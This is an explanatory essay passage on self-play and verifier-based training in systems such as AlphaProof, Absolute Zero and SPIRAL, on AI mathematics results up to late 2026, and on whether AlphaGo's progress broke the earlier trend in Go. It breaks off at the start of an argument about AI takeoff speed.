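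Some outcomes also can't be predicted from the information available. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2020) call structure prediction "typically underspecified" in their contest slides, *AlphaFold 2*, because a protein's shape can depend on other molecules that the sequence does not reveal. One protein in the 2020 contest, a transporter in a cell membrane, switches between opening inwards and outwards. Nothing in the sequence showed which form the laboratory had captured, so DeepMind's team submitted both. Their third-ranked prediction matched the measurement, and a later study suggests that their first-ranked one correctly predicted the other form.

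Uncertainty in weather forecasting resembles the hidden cards in poker. Small errors in the starting conditions grow from day to day, so WeatherNext produces many possible futures for each storm, 50 in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026. A better model can give more accurate probabilities and rule out more of the tracks. But even the best possible forecast for a hurricane five days away would still be a spread of tracks, and it is unclear how much narrower than today's it could be.

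## Mathematics, algorithms and language models trained by self-play

Proving a theorem, like predicting a protein's shape, involves no opponent. But a computer can check every step of a proof, whereas a predicted protein shape needs a laboratory to confirm it. A computer can also run a program and check its output. A learning system can therefore make any number of attempts at a proof or program and have each one checked. The checking program, or verifier, determines whether an attempt succeeded, as the rules of Go determine who won.

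In Go, an equally strong opponent keeps producing new positions of about the right difficulty. Mathematics has no comparable supply of problems. A system that practises on a fixed list will eventually solve all the easy problems reliably and still fail the hard ones, which leaves it little to learn from. Developers have therefore had the system itself, or a second model, produce new problems.

### AlphaTensor

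*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi et al., 2022) describes DeepMind's AlphaTensor, which treats finding ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) in fewer steps as a single-player game. The schoolbook method for two 4×4 matrices uses 64 multiplications, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method uses 49. Each move in AlphaTensor's game adds one multiplication to a scheme. The game ends when the scheme gives the right product for any two matrices, and shorter games score higher. AlphaTensor also made its own practice puzzles with known solutions by adding random moves together.

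For 4×4 matrices of zeros and ones, with arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0, AlphaTensor found a scheme with 47 multiplications. That is only 4 per cent fewer than the 49 in Strassen's scheme, but nobody had improved on 49 in half a century. AlphaTensor's play was not perfect, since within days the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer cut its scheme for 5×5 matrices from 96 multiplications to 95.

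### AlphaProof and the proof checker Lean

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, also from DeepMind, which looks for proofs of any statement written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Lean displays what is known so far and what remains to be proved. The user types a command called a tactic, such as one that splits a claim into cases, and Lean either carries it out or rejects it. When nothing remains to be proved, a small core program checks the whole argument.

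In AlphaProof's version of the game, each tactic is a move that scores −1, so a proof of 12 tactics scores −12. If a proof splits into two parts that take 5 and 9 further tactics, only the longer part counts, and the score from that point is −9. A network with 3 billion parameters suggests tactics and estimates the score from the current position, and a tree search like AlphaZero's uses both. Hubert and colleagues had to change the search in two ways. A tactic can be almost any line of text, so the search samples some suggestions and draws more along the important lines. Where a proof splits into parts, the search has to solve all of them, whereas a player choosing a move needs only one good option.

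AlphaProof's network first trained on about 300 billion tokens (fragments of words) of code and mathematics, then learned to imitate some 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean. It began to learn from its own attempts after this training, rather than starting from random play.

Every game of Go begins with an empty board, but mathematics "lacks a single, universal initial state" (Hubert et al.), so AlphaProof needed a huge number of starting points. Another language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into roughly 80 million Lean statements. Many of the translations presumably changed the problem's meaning, but this did little harm, because a mistranslated problem is still a statement that is either provable or not. AlphaProof was told at random to prove or disprove each one, so it could learn from false statements too. As training went on,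 it proved or disproved a growing share of the statements.

AlphaProof learns from its own search, as AlphaZero does, but this is not self-play in the strict sense because AlphaProof never plays against a copy of itself.

The main training took about 80,000 TPU-days on a recent Google chip with a peak speed of about 920 trillion operations a second. At a third of that speed, the total is

80,000 days × 86,400 seconds × 307 trillion ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

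This is about six times as much as AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run. At Google's list price of roughly $2.70 an hour for the chip, it would cost about $5 million.

### Compute per problem and the 2024 Olympiad

AlphaProof can also use a great deal of compute on a single problem. The simplest way is to search for longer. When that fails, it trains further on variants of that problem, such as special cases and generalisations, and can work through millions of them. People do something similar when they try a simpler version of a problem first.

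| Compute per problem | Effect on the share of problems solved | Cost at $2.70 per TPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes of search | Starting point | 9 cents |
| 12 TPU-hours of search | More than 10 points higher | $32 |
| Hundreds of TPU-days of training on variants | Another 15 points higher | About $6,500 per 100 TPU-days |

These gains are for past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, and from the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates. The first step up in the table takes 360 times as much compute, and the second takes at least a few hundred times as much again.

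At the July 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest of the contest. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal, so the best system at the time was still below the best teenagers. Contestants get nine hours over two days, while AlphaProof needed several days of computation, and people had translated the problems into Lean for it.

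### Language models that set their own tasks

Language models can learn in the same way, and in some experiments they also write the problems. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one model plays two roles. As proposer, it writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. As solver, it sees two of the three items (program, input and output) and has to work out the third. For example, it might see a program and its output and have to find an input that produces that output. Python then checks the answer. The only example the researchers supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged.

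The proposer is rewarded for writing tasks that are hard for the solver but not impossible. The solver tries each task eight times, and the proposer's reward is the share of attempts that fail, or zero if all eight fail. A task solved once in eight attempts therefore earns 0.875, and one that is always solved or never solved earns nothing.

*ANCORA* (Yang, 2026) applies the idea to programs with a proof of correctness. The model writes a specification, which states exactly what a program must do, and then tries to write a program that provably meets it. The compiler of the verification tool Verus accepts or rejects the result. As proposer, the model earns a reward only if exactly one of eight attempts to meet its specification succeeds.

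Training the proposer mattered much more in Yang's system than in Absolute Zero. When Yang stopped updating the model on its proposals, progress stalled by step 300, and the model ended 14.4 points behind the full system at step 499. Absolute Zero lost only 1.4 points when Zhao and colleagues left its proposer untrained. Yang also tried updating the model on its proposals but not its solutions, and the proposed problems became trivial or impossible and the model got worse than it had been at the start. Yang's comparisons are single runs. Valid problems are also harder to write in Yang's task, where most attempts at a Verus specification are useless, than in Absolute Zero's, where almost any short Python program will do.

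### Language models that play games

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is closer to AlphaZero, because its model plays real games against itself. The games are noughts and crosses, a poker game with three cards, and a simple trading game. The model writes out its reasoning before each move, the game's code decides who won, and training makes the winner's reasoning and moves more likely. Liu and colleagues wanted to know whether the reasoning carries over to mathematics and science questions, rather than to build a strong player of these games.

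Models eventually have nothing left to learn from simple games, though. Once both sides play noughts and crosses properly, every game is a draw. In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on SPIRAL's three games, and the share of draws rose from around 10 per cent to between 25 and 31 per cent. They had GPT-5 write new games instead, and 26 of the 80 it proposed passed all the tests.

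The tests matter because a model trained on a faulty game learns the wrong lesson. Li and colleagues planted 30 faulty versions to check whether their tests would detect them. One kind of fault named the loser as the winner. Those games still ran, ended and gave consistent results, so they passed every automatic replay test. Only a comparison with a second version, which a different model had written from the same rules, revealed the fault. Similarly, the proof checker Lean can guarantee that a proof is valid, but not that the statement it proves means what its author intended.

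### Gains and costs

| System | Who sets the tasks | What checks them | Average or benchmark score | Training | Do gains level off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | The model itself | Python | 40.2 → 50.4 (7 billion parameters) | 500 steps on A800 processors | At 3 billion parameters, after about 200 steps; larger models kept improving |
| SPIRAL | People, who wrote three games | The game's code | 34.0 → 44.5 (4 billion) | 400 steps on eight H100s | Draws rise as play improves |
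| GameSmith | GPT-5 | The game's code, after tests | 45.5 → 62.5 by imitation, then 64.9 by self-play (4 billion) | About 760 GPU-hours per self-play run | Best result reported from step 120 of 200 |
| ANCORA | The model itself | The Verus compiler | 26.6 → 81.5 (3 billion) | About 200 GPU-hours, or 300 with earlier stages | Yes, at about 81 |

The scores come from different tests, so the table does not rank the methods. Although SPIRAL and GameSmith started from the same model, their starting scores differ by more than 11 points.

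GameSmith is the most informative about what self-play contributes. The model first learned to imitate a larger model playing the same games, which gave 17.0 of the 19.4 points gained, and self-play then added the other 2.4. Averaged over the runs, the self-play stage took about 34 times as many GPU-hours as the imitation stage, although the imitation figure seems to leave out the larger model's games. On three other models, self-play added 2.8, 0.9 and 0.3 points.

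Liu and colleagues had found the opposite. Self-play raised the score by 10.5 points, compared with 5.7 for imitating 25,000 games by the same larger model. The two results are hard to reconcile, and differences in how the groups prepared the imitation data may be the reason. Either way, a large gain over an untrained starting model does not mean that self-play would add much to a model that has already learned reasoning from a stronger one.

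The improvement also seems to carry over through the written reasoning rather than the games. When Li and colleagues trained the model on the moves without the reasoning, its score fell from 45.5 to 28.8. In SPIRAL, training on three-card poker alone brought the score to 43.4, nearly as high as training on all three games together.

ANCORA's jump to 81.5 per cent also needs a caveat, because the model practised on the benchmark's own specifications, though without most of the solutions. When it practised on one benchmark and was tested on two others, its score rose from 8.8 to 36.2 per cent on one and from 6.2 to 17.2 per cent on the other. These are still big improvements for about 300 GPU-hours, which would cost a few hundred dollars to rent.

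None of the four systems comes near the best mathematicians or programmers. They are small models, and the Absolute Zero model in the table solved 20 per cent of a set of problems from a US school contest after training. The experiments show that a model can improve without anyone writing problems for it, but they can't show how far a large model would improve this way.

### Does the training add abilities or sharpen old ones?

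A higher score does not always mean that a model can do something new. A model that solves a problem in 2 per cent of its attempts has an 87 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). If training raises its success rate to 90 per cent, its score on a single attempt will rise sharply, but it could already solve the problem before training.

Yue and colleagues (2025), some of whom also worked on Absolute Zero, made this objection in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared base models with the same models after training with a verifier. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts at each problem, but with many attempts the base models caught up and often solved more problems. On this view, training makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, and sometimes narrows the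 range of problems it can solve.

Yang's results partly fit. On one benchmark of 74 tasks, the trained model solved 30 in all of 100 attempts, 40 in none, and the other four in some. Training had made the model very consistent, so ten attempts instead of one raised its score only from 44.1 to 45.9 per cent. An earlier method scored 36.8 per cent with one attempt but 53.7 per cent with ten. These results do not show whether the starting model could have solved the same 30 tasks by luck.

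In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue instead that systems trained by reward do create new knowledge, and much of their evidence comes from games. During its 40-day run, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over centuries, then dropped some of them for its own, which professionals now study.

The Go example also shows a weakness in the sharpening argument. There is no useful difference between sharpening an ability and adding one when the untrained system would almost never succeed. AlphaGo Zero could be said to have only sharpened what was there at the start, because a program that moves at random has some chance of playing any legal game, including a brilliant one. But if a random player finds a good move one time in 20, it will play 100 good moves in a row about once in 10¹³⁰ games. The important questions are how many attempts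 the untrained system would have needed and whether anyone could have run that many.

AlphaProof gives the best evidence on this in mathematics. After training, it solved about 30 per cent of past Olympiad problems with only 300 simulations each. Earlier versions could not reach that level even with vastly more search, which is hard to explain as a modest gain in reliability. AlphaProof also trained for far longer than the small language models, and on tens of millions of problems. The two sides may therefore both be right about the systems they studied. A short run mostly makes a model more consistent, while a long run with enough new problems can enable it to solve problems it would not have solved through repeated attempts.

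### Compute curves for reinforcement learning

The largest published study of how these gains grow with compute does not involve self-play. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours training language models by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward, on problems with checkable answers. They fitted the results with an S-shaped curve:

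score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

Here C is the training compute, R₀ is the score before training and A is the ceiling. M is the compute that gives half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, a run with ten times M gets 91 per cent of the possible gain and one with 100 times M gets 99 per cent. Curves from the early part of a run predicted the later part well, including for one run of 100,000 GPU-hours.

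The fraction in this formula has the same shape as the Elo formula. If each problem is treated as an opponent of fixed strength, and the model gains 400 × B Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute, its expected score follows exactly this curve. A flattening score on a fixed set of problems can therefore hide steady progress of the kind seen in Hex, because a model that already solves nearly all of them can barely raise its score, whereas a harder set would show the progress again.

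This can't explain a ceiling well below 100 per cent, though. With such a ceiling, the method would fail to solve some problems however much compute it used. Khatri and colleagues found that some changes to the training method moved the ceiling, while many others only changed how quickly the model approached it. Because the problems came from a fixed collection, the curves do not show whether a model that writes its own problems would get further. GameSmith provides a little evidence that variety helps. With the same amount of imitation data, going from 4 to 23 kinds of game raised the average score from 59.1 to 63.5, whereas more data from the same games stopped helping after about 1,000 recorded games.

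### From the 2024 Olympiad to the end of 2026

A year after AlphaProof's silver medal, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad, enough for gold. The models wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without Lean, within the contestants' time limit. Both developers mentioned reinforcement learning but gave few details, and neither said that its model had trained against copies of itself.

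Models also improved quickly on harder tests. FrontierMath is a collection of unpublished problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. When Epoch AI released it in November 2024, the best models solved less than 2 per cent. Benjamin Todd, a writer who follows AI forecasts closely and expected faster progress than most, predicted 32 per cent by the end of 2026. He reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) that models had reached 94 per cent by September 2026.

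On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 research problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch (October 2026). The model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). It therefore solved or made progress on about 9 per cent of them. About 45 per cent of the papers came with proofs that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project (November 2026).

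Results on some famous problems followed within weeks. On 26 October, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s (Scott Aaronson describes both in a November 2026 blog post). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, also appeared in November.

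Crediting self-play with any of this would be a guess, because the developers have not published an account of their training comparable to the AlphaProof paper. They may well use verifiers and generated problems, since both methods are public and proof checkers are easy to build into training. But the models also learned from an enormous amount of human mathematics, and nobody outside the companies can say how much each of these contributed.

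### How far beyond mathematicians

There is no Elo rating for mathematics, so the answer depends on what one counts.

On problems with a known answer, the best models are now clearly ahead of any individual. In 2025 Epoch AI gave 23 FrontierMath problems to eight teams made up of about 40 mathematicians and strong students. The average team solved 19 per cent in four and a half hours, and the teams together solved 35 per cent. They would have done much better with more time and the right specialists, so the gap to the best models' 94 per cent overstates the difference in skill. As with protein structures, scores are now so close to the maximum that the test can measure little further improvement.

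Open problems have no such limit, but results on them are harder to interpret. If specialists have failed to solve a problem for 40 years, a system that solves it has gone beyond what any of them managed. VP ≠ VNP and the Riemann hypothesis are problems of this kind. Many of the 4,000 problems in OpenAI's list are probably less famous, and some may have been open mainly because few people had tried them. OpenAI's model also made no reported progress on about nine in ten. Nobody knows what share a large group of mathematicians would have solved in a year, so the model's margin over humans can't be calculated.

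The lead in speed is easier to see. In 2024 AlphaProof took days over problems that contestants had hours to solve. Two years later, a single release contained 722 manuscripts, as many as a mathematician who writes two papers a year would produce in about 360 years. More than half came without computer-checkable proofs, so people still have to read those, and proofs may now be arriving faster than anyone can understand them.

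It is less clear whether the systems are cheaper than people. At list prices, AlphaProof's hardest problems cost thousands of dollars each, far more than a contestant costs but less than a few months of a professor's salary. The models of late 2026 may be much cheaper per problem, or they may use far more compute on each. A fair figure would also have to include the cost of the nine failures for every success.

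There is no sign that machines are better than people at choosing questions. People posed the Riemann hypothesis, VP ≠ VNP and the Yang–Mills problem decades before a machine worked on them. The Yang–Mills proof also relied on earlier human work, which the experts who reviewed it said OpenAI had not properly credited (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026). Absolute Zero and ANCORA invent their own problems, but they are rewarded for problems the model can only just solve. Mathematicians want questions whose answers would explain something or lead to other results, and no verifier can yet check for that.

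## Whether the human level was passed by a jump in the trend

Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, quotes Jon Diamond, president of the British Go Association, who called AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui a "large, sudden jump in strength". The AI proofs of late 2026 looked just as sudden, but mathematics, unlike chess and Go, has no long record of playing strength to compare them with. People who expect AI to advance in jumps tend to cite Go, while those who expect steady progress tend to cite chess.

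### Counting a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a jump by how many years early it came. The researchers take a record, such as the height of the tallest building, and estimate how fast it had been rising. They divide the new advance by that rate and subtract the years that passed since the last record. They call the result a discontinuity, which is moderate if it is between 10 and 100 years and large if it is 100 years or more. It is "robust" if a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point plainly departs from it.

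The answer depends heavily on choices made in the calculation. Suppose the best program for some game rises from 1,000 Elo to 1,500 in 15 years, and to 2,000 in the next five. A year later, a new program reaches 2,600. The average rate over the first 20 years was 50 points a year, so the 600-point gain equals 12 years of progress at that rate. Because it took one year, the discontinuity is 11 years.

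| Measure | Earlier rate per year | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|
| Elo, trend over 20 years | 50 points | 11 years |
| Elo, trend over the last 5 years | 100 points | 5 years |
| Elo, trend over 20 years, half the gain credited to extra hardware | 50 points | 5 years |
| Elo, trend over the last 5 years, half the gain credited to extra hardware | 100 points | 2 years |
| Expected score against a champion rated 2,800, trend over 20 years | 0.05 percentage points | 466 years |

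All five rows describe the same program. The figure in the last row is so large because the expected score took 20 years to reach 1 per cent and then rose to 24 per cent in one year. A straight line fits such a curve poorly, and fitting an exponential instead reduces the 466 years to 10.

According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers chose between straight lines and exponentials by eye, leaning towards exponentials in doubtful cases. They started a new trend once a faster pace had lasted for two advances in a row. These rules are sensible, but a result near the ten-year threshold could easily fall on either side of it.

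Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) argues that Elo is the natural measure for chess, rather than an exponential version of it. The US federation divides players into classes that are each 200 Elo points wide. Chess officials adopted Elo long before the debate about AI, so nobody chose it to make progress in AI look smooth or sudden, which is a good reason to prefer it.

### Chess from 1984 to 2018

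AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* applies the method to the top program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list in each year from 1984 to 2018. The ratings rose in a nearly straight line, with no discontinuity of ten years or more. The only discontinuity that stood out was a four-year jump in 2008.

Part of that jump came from better hardware. The association moved some programs to a computer with eight times as much memory and a faster processor, just as a new version of Rybka took the lead. Two other rating lists show a big jump at about the same time with no change in hardware, so better software must account for the rest. The jump, the largest in the series, came after Rybka had passed the human record in 2006.

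The list leaves out two important systems, though neither looks like a jump of ten years. It covers only programs on standard hardware, which excludes Deep Blue, because that ran on chips IBM designed for chess. If Deep Blue was as strong as Kasparov in 1997, it was several years ahead of programs on ordinary computers. The list also omits AlphaZero, whose lead of 52 to 100 points over Stockfish equals one or two years of progress at the long-run rate for chess programs, about 43 points a year.

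### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts looked at 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Twenty of the trends had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, and 15 had at least one of a hundred years. Twelve trends, or 32 per cent, had a discontinuity that was both large and robust.

Nuclear weapons caused a jump equal to about 7,000 years of earlier progress in energy per weight of explosive. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic caused a jump of about 350 years in the speed at which a military payload could cross the ocean. Some famous advances caused no jump of even ten years. Penicillin caused none that large in US deaths from syphilis. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped start the boom in deep learning, caused none that large in error rates, although there were only two years of earlier results to compare it with.

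AI Impacts points out that the 32 per cent is an upper bound, because the researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* gives a separate estimate based on 50 technologies, 12 of which seemed to have big discontinuities. It assumes that a third of those 12 would turn out to be large and robust on closer inspection, which gives 4 in 50, or 8 per cent, though even that may be too high.

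The frequency of large jumps also varied with the kind of measure. Sixteen of the 38 trends track a single feature of a product, such as the size of ships, and 11 of them had a large jump. Six others track how well a product does its job, and none of them had one. Playing strength is closer to the second kind because it is what programmers are trying to improve. Six trends is a small sample, but it suggests that large jumps should be rarer in game ratings than in the 38 trends overall.

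### AlphaGo's hardware

Go is the difficult case, and it is not among AI Impacts' case studies. According to Grace, Go programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner to champion, but the last part went very quickly. Brundage, writing just before the match against Lee Sedol, argued that the jump was smaller than it looked.

Go programs had begun to improve quickly again, after a few slow years, before DeepMind announced its result. Facebook's darkfmcts3, which used neural networks, rose by two or three dan within a few months and reached a solid amateur 5 dan. An experimental version of the program Zen, which also used neural networks, briefly reached 7 dan on the server KGS in January 2016.

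AlphaGo also ran on far more hardware than its rivals. Its largest version used 280 graphics processors (GPUs) and 1,920 ordinary processors (CPUs). Crazy Stone, one of the best earlier programs, used no GPUs and somewhat fewer than 48 CPUs. Darkfmcts3 used up to 64 GPUs but only 8 CPUs.

DeepMind had tested the same program on machines of different sizes. With one GPU and 48 CPUs, AlphaGo was rated about 2,200 Elo, only slightly above Crazy Stone and Zen. On the largest cluster it was rated well above 3,000, so more hardware alone raised it from amateur to professional strength. The gain was at least 800 points for 280 times as many GPUs, or about 330 points for each tenfold increase.

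This shows that a comparison between AlphaGo's largest version and Crazy Stone mixes up two causes. It does not show that Crazy Stone would have been as strong on the same cluster, which Brundage suggests testing. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo's networks, without look-ahead, played at about the level of the best earlier programs, which simulated thousands of random games. Playing without look-ahead takes little computation, so the hardware AlphaGo used during games can't explain that result.

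Correcting for hardware can also go too far, because computers had been getting faster all along and some of the earlier progress in Go came from that. A fair correction would remove only the effect of the hardware DeepMind used beyond the normal rate of growth, and nobody had worked out what that rate was.

Brundage also allowed for differences in people and data. DeepMind had a team of 15 to 20, compared with one or two people at Facebook, and trained AlphaGo on a large collection of human games. Brundage thought AlphaGo's raw performance might be a few years ahead of schedule. It was unclear whether AlphaGo was ahead of a trend that accounted for hardware, data and effort, because hardly anyone had tried to model one.

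### Five, six or ten years ahead

Brundage wrote before AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which make the case for a jump much stronger. The best-known estimate that includes AlphaGo Zero comes from a 2021 online discussion between Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who study how fast AI might advance. Christiano gave all the figures, and Yudkowsky disputed them.

Christiano first measured progress in handicap stones. Go programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980, and the best of them had reached amateur 4 or 5 dan by 2012. About four years later, AlphaGo Fan was four or five stones stronger, roughly on trend, and Christiano attributed one of those stones to more computation per move. AlphaGo Zero then added about eight more. (Christiano calls the program AlphaZero but cites the AlphaGo Zero paper.) This put Go programs 7 to 10 stones ahead of the trend. Christiano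 attributed about three of those stones to computation and concluded that Go was perhaps six years ahead of schedule, or five if the ratings were inflated.

Later that day, in the same discussion, Christiano dropped the initial estimate of five or six years and redid the calculation in Elo. AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate of around 200 points a year, that is 16 years of progress in five years, which put Go 11 years ahead of the earlier trend. Christiano lowered this to between seven and nine years because at least two of the years came from the hardware used during play, and because games between related programs exaggerate the gaps. Christiano then added a note that the best guess was "probably 10 years ahead".

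The same rate shows when the lead built up. Christiano's figures put the best program of 2012 at about 1,985 on DeepMind's scale. Counting from the middle of that year gives the following:

| Program | Date | Elo | Progress since 2012, in years at the old rate | Years that had passed | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3,144 | 5.8 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 | 8.8 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
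| AlphaGo Master | May 2017 | 4,858 | 14.4 | 4.9 | 9.5 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | 16.0 | 5.3 | 10.7 |

At the old rate, programs would have reached Ke Jie's rating of about 3,700 in early 2021, some five years after AlphaGo Lee did.

No single step in the table equals ten years of progress, the standard AI Impacts uses for a jump. The largest, from AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Master, equals 4.4 years. The step to AlphaGo Fan may have been about as big, because Brundage's figures suggest that the best programs were still at 2,200 or below shortly before it. Rising from 2,200 to AlphaGo Fan's 3,144 would take nearly five years at 200 points a year. Within two years, Go had several of these smaller jumps, which together were large enough to meet the standard.

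The choice of starting date can still overturn this conclusion. If the best program improved only from 1,985 to 2,200 points between 2012 and late 2015, it gained about 65 points a year. Measured against that period alone, AlphaGo Fan's jump was equal to more than 14 years of progress.

The last two rows are the least reliable because the highest ratings come from games between versions of AlphaGo. If AlphaGo Zero was 860 points above Ke Jie, a cautious estimate, it was 7.6 years ahead instead of 10.7. Subtracting two years for hardware leaves a lead of five to six years. Christiano started from this figure, but it is a lower limit, so a lead of five to ten years is consistent with the evidence.

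### Whether DeepMind's spending explains the lead

One explanation is that hardly anybody had invested in Go before DeepMind did. Christiano defends this view in an earlier exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), and expects things to be easier to improve when people have spent little on them. On this view, predicting AlphaGo Zero would require knowing how playing strength depends on research spending and allowing for the change from a single programmer to a large team.

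Training compute jumped at about the same time as playing strength, which fits this account. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero used over ten times as much compute as any earlier AI system, and researchers who study compute trends often treat them as outliers. Including them hardly changes the estimated growth rate across all systems but makes the data much noisier. The trend for record-setting systems fits far better without them.

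Chess provides better evidence, because DeepMind used nearly the same method in chess as in Go. Programmers had worked on chess for decades, and AlphaZero was one or two years ahead of the trend. In Go, which few people had worked on, the lead was at least five years. Draws make AlphaZero's lead in chess look smaller, but they also made earlier programs' gains look smaller, so they probably don't account for the whole difference between the two games.

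More computers explain only part of the improvement. AlphaGo Zero played on a twelfth as many TPUs as AlphaGo Lee but was far stronger, partly because its network was better designed.

Strong Go programs such as KataGo also soon became much cheaper to train. The researcher Eric Jang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a few thousand dollars of rented compute is now enough for work that once took a DeepMind team and millions of dollars. If the jump had come from computing budgets alone, it should have stayed expensive to repeat.

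Still, KataGo's developer knew from the start that the method worked, because DeepMind had paid to find out. Investment explains most of the lead if it includes the salaries of 15 to 20 researchers as well as the machines. Christiano's figures suggest that computing power alone explains two or three years of it.

Brundage also infers that if DeepMind had started the project 10 or 20 years later, cheaper hardware might have taken the same algorithms from amateur level to well beyond professionals in one jump. On the hardware of 10 or 20 years earlier, those algorithms probably could not have produced a superhuman program. The longer a field goes without serious investment, the bigger the jump when somebody invests. No such gap built up in chess, because programmers used each new generation of computers as it arrived.

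### Whether the break came at the human level

Go's trend did break, but there is little sign that the break was related to the human level. AlphaGo was about two and a half years ahead of the trend when it beat Fan Hui, who was well below the world's best. The lead was about five years when AlphaGo reached the top of the human range, a rating of 3,700, and it roughly doubled again over the next year and a half. AlphaGo Zero's rating also rose smoothly past 3,700 during training, as one would expect of a program that had never seen a human game.

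The break seemed to come at the human level partly because of how DeepMind published its results. The first three versions of AlphaGo became known through games against leading professionals, which drew attention to the human level. Only AlphaGo Zero was presented through its games against other programs. Only people inside the company could see the months of improvement between these results.

The trend in chess also had no jump at the human level, at least for programs on ordinary computers. In protein structure prediction, AlphaFold 2 came much earlier than expected, but there was no human level for it to pass.

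### Whether anyone could have forecast it

Yudkowsky cares less about whether a smooth curve exists than about whether anyone could have used it beforehand. In the exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky argues that AlphaGo broke the trend in Go even though it contained very little that was new compared with earlier AI technology. Its technical forerunners would not form a smooth line on a graph of playing strength. In the later discussion, Yudkowsky adds that people can always explain afterwards why an event was normal, and does not recall AI researchers announcing a year ahead that they were about to beat strong professionals and then the world champion.

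The essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates the problem with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15 produces only a paper in a minor journal, while the year it goes from 66 to 200 transforms society. Once somebody works out the right measure, the growth turns out to have been steady, but that would not have helped anyone at the time.

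A free enough choice of curve can make almost any jump disappear. In AI Impacts' data on ship sizes, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships has eleven discontinuities of more than ten years against a linear or exponential trend, and none against a hyperbola. Changing the curve also moves the *Great Eastern*, a civilian steamship, from about 400 years ahead of the trend to 11 or 13.

Yudkowsky suspected something similar in Christiano's use of stones and asked what the chess graph would look like if it measured handicaps in pawns. He also thought that going from amateur 5 dan to the top professional rank in four years was an enormous leap. Christiano answered that a "stone" here was just a fixed number of Elo points, and that the graph of earlier progress dated from 2014. This is a good answer to the doubt about the measure, because Elo and the rate of about a stone a year were both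 in use before AlphaGo.

People had also used the trend to make forecasts, with mixed results. In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended it and predicted superhuman play in four years, one year too early. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2014 that programs were gaining about one dan a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, also expected it to take another ten years. Michael Bowling, a leading computer poker researcher, told Brundage in 2015 that it would take five years at most.

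These forecasts run from 2015 to the mid-2020s, and the champion-level program came in 2016. Yamashita's success was probably partly luck, since Brundage thinks that repeating the calculation after the slow years that followed 2011 would have given a later date. The trend was good enough to predict that a program would probably reach champion level at Go within 15 years or so, but not to predict the year.

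The corrections for hardware and effort are much easier to criticize as hindsight. An outsider applying them in 2014 would have had to guess that Google was about to put hundreds of processors and a large team to work on Go. However, at a meeting about a year before the announcement, researchers who work on AI for games generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress in Go.

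Forecasting became much easier once DeepMind had published AlphaGo's result against Fan Hui. Brundage extrapolated from DeepMind's tests of AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware, which allowed two seconds a move, to the equivalent of about five minutes a move. This gave a projected rating of around 3,500, close to Lee Sedol's, before counting any improvement in the program itself. Just before the match with Lee, forecasters on two public prediction sites gave AlphaGo about a 65 per cent chance of winning. But DeepMind had kept the October win over Fan Hui secret until late January, so outsiders had only about six weeks to use the new information.

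## From games to AI in general: the argument from a narrow human range

People argue about the jump in Go mainly because they want to predict something else: how fast a more general AI would go from the level of an ordinary person to well beyond any expert. Yudkowsky has argued since 2008 that it would happen very quickly. The argument has five steps:

1. Human brains differ very little in design.
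2. Human abilities therefore fill only a narrow band of what is possible.
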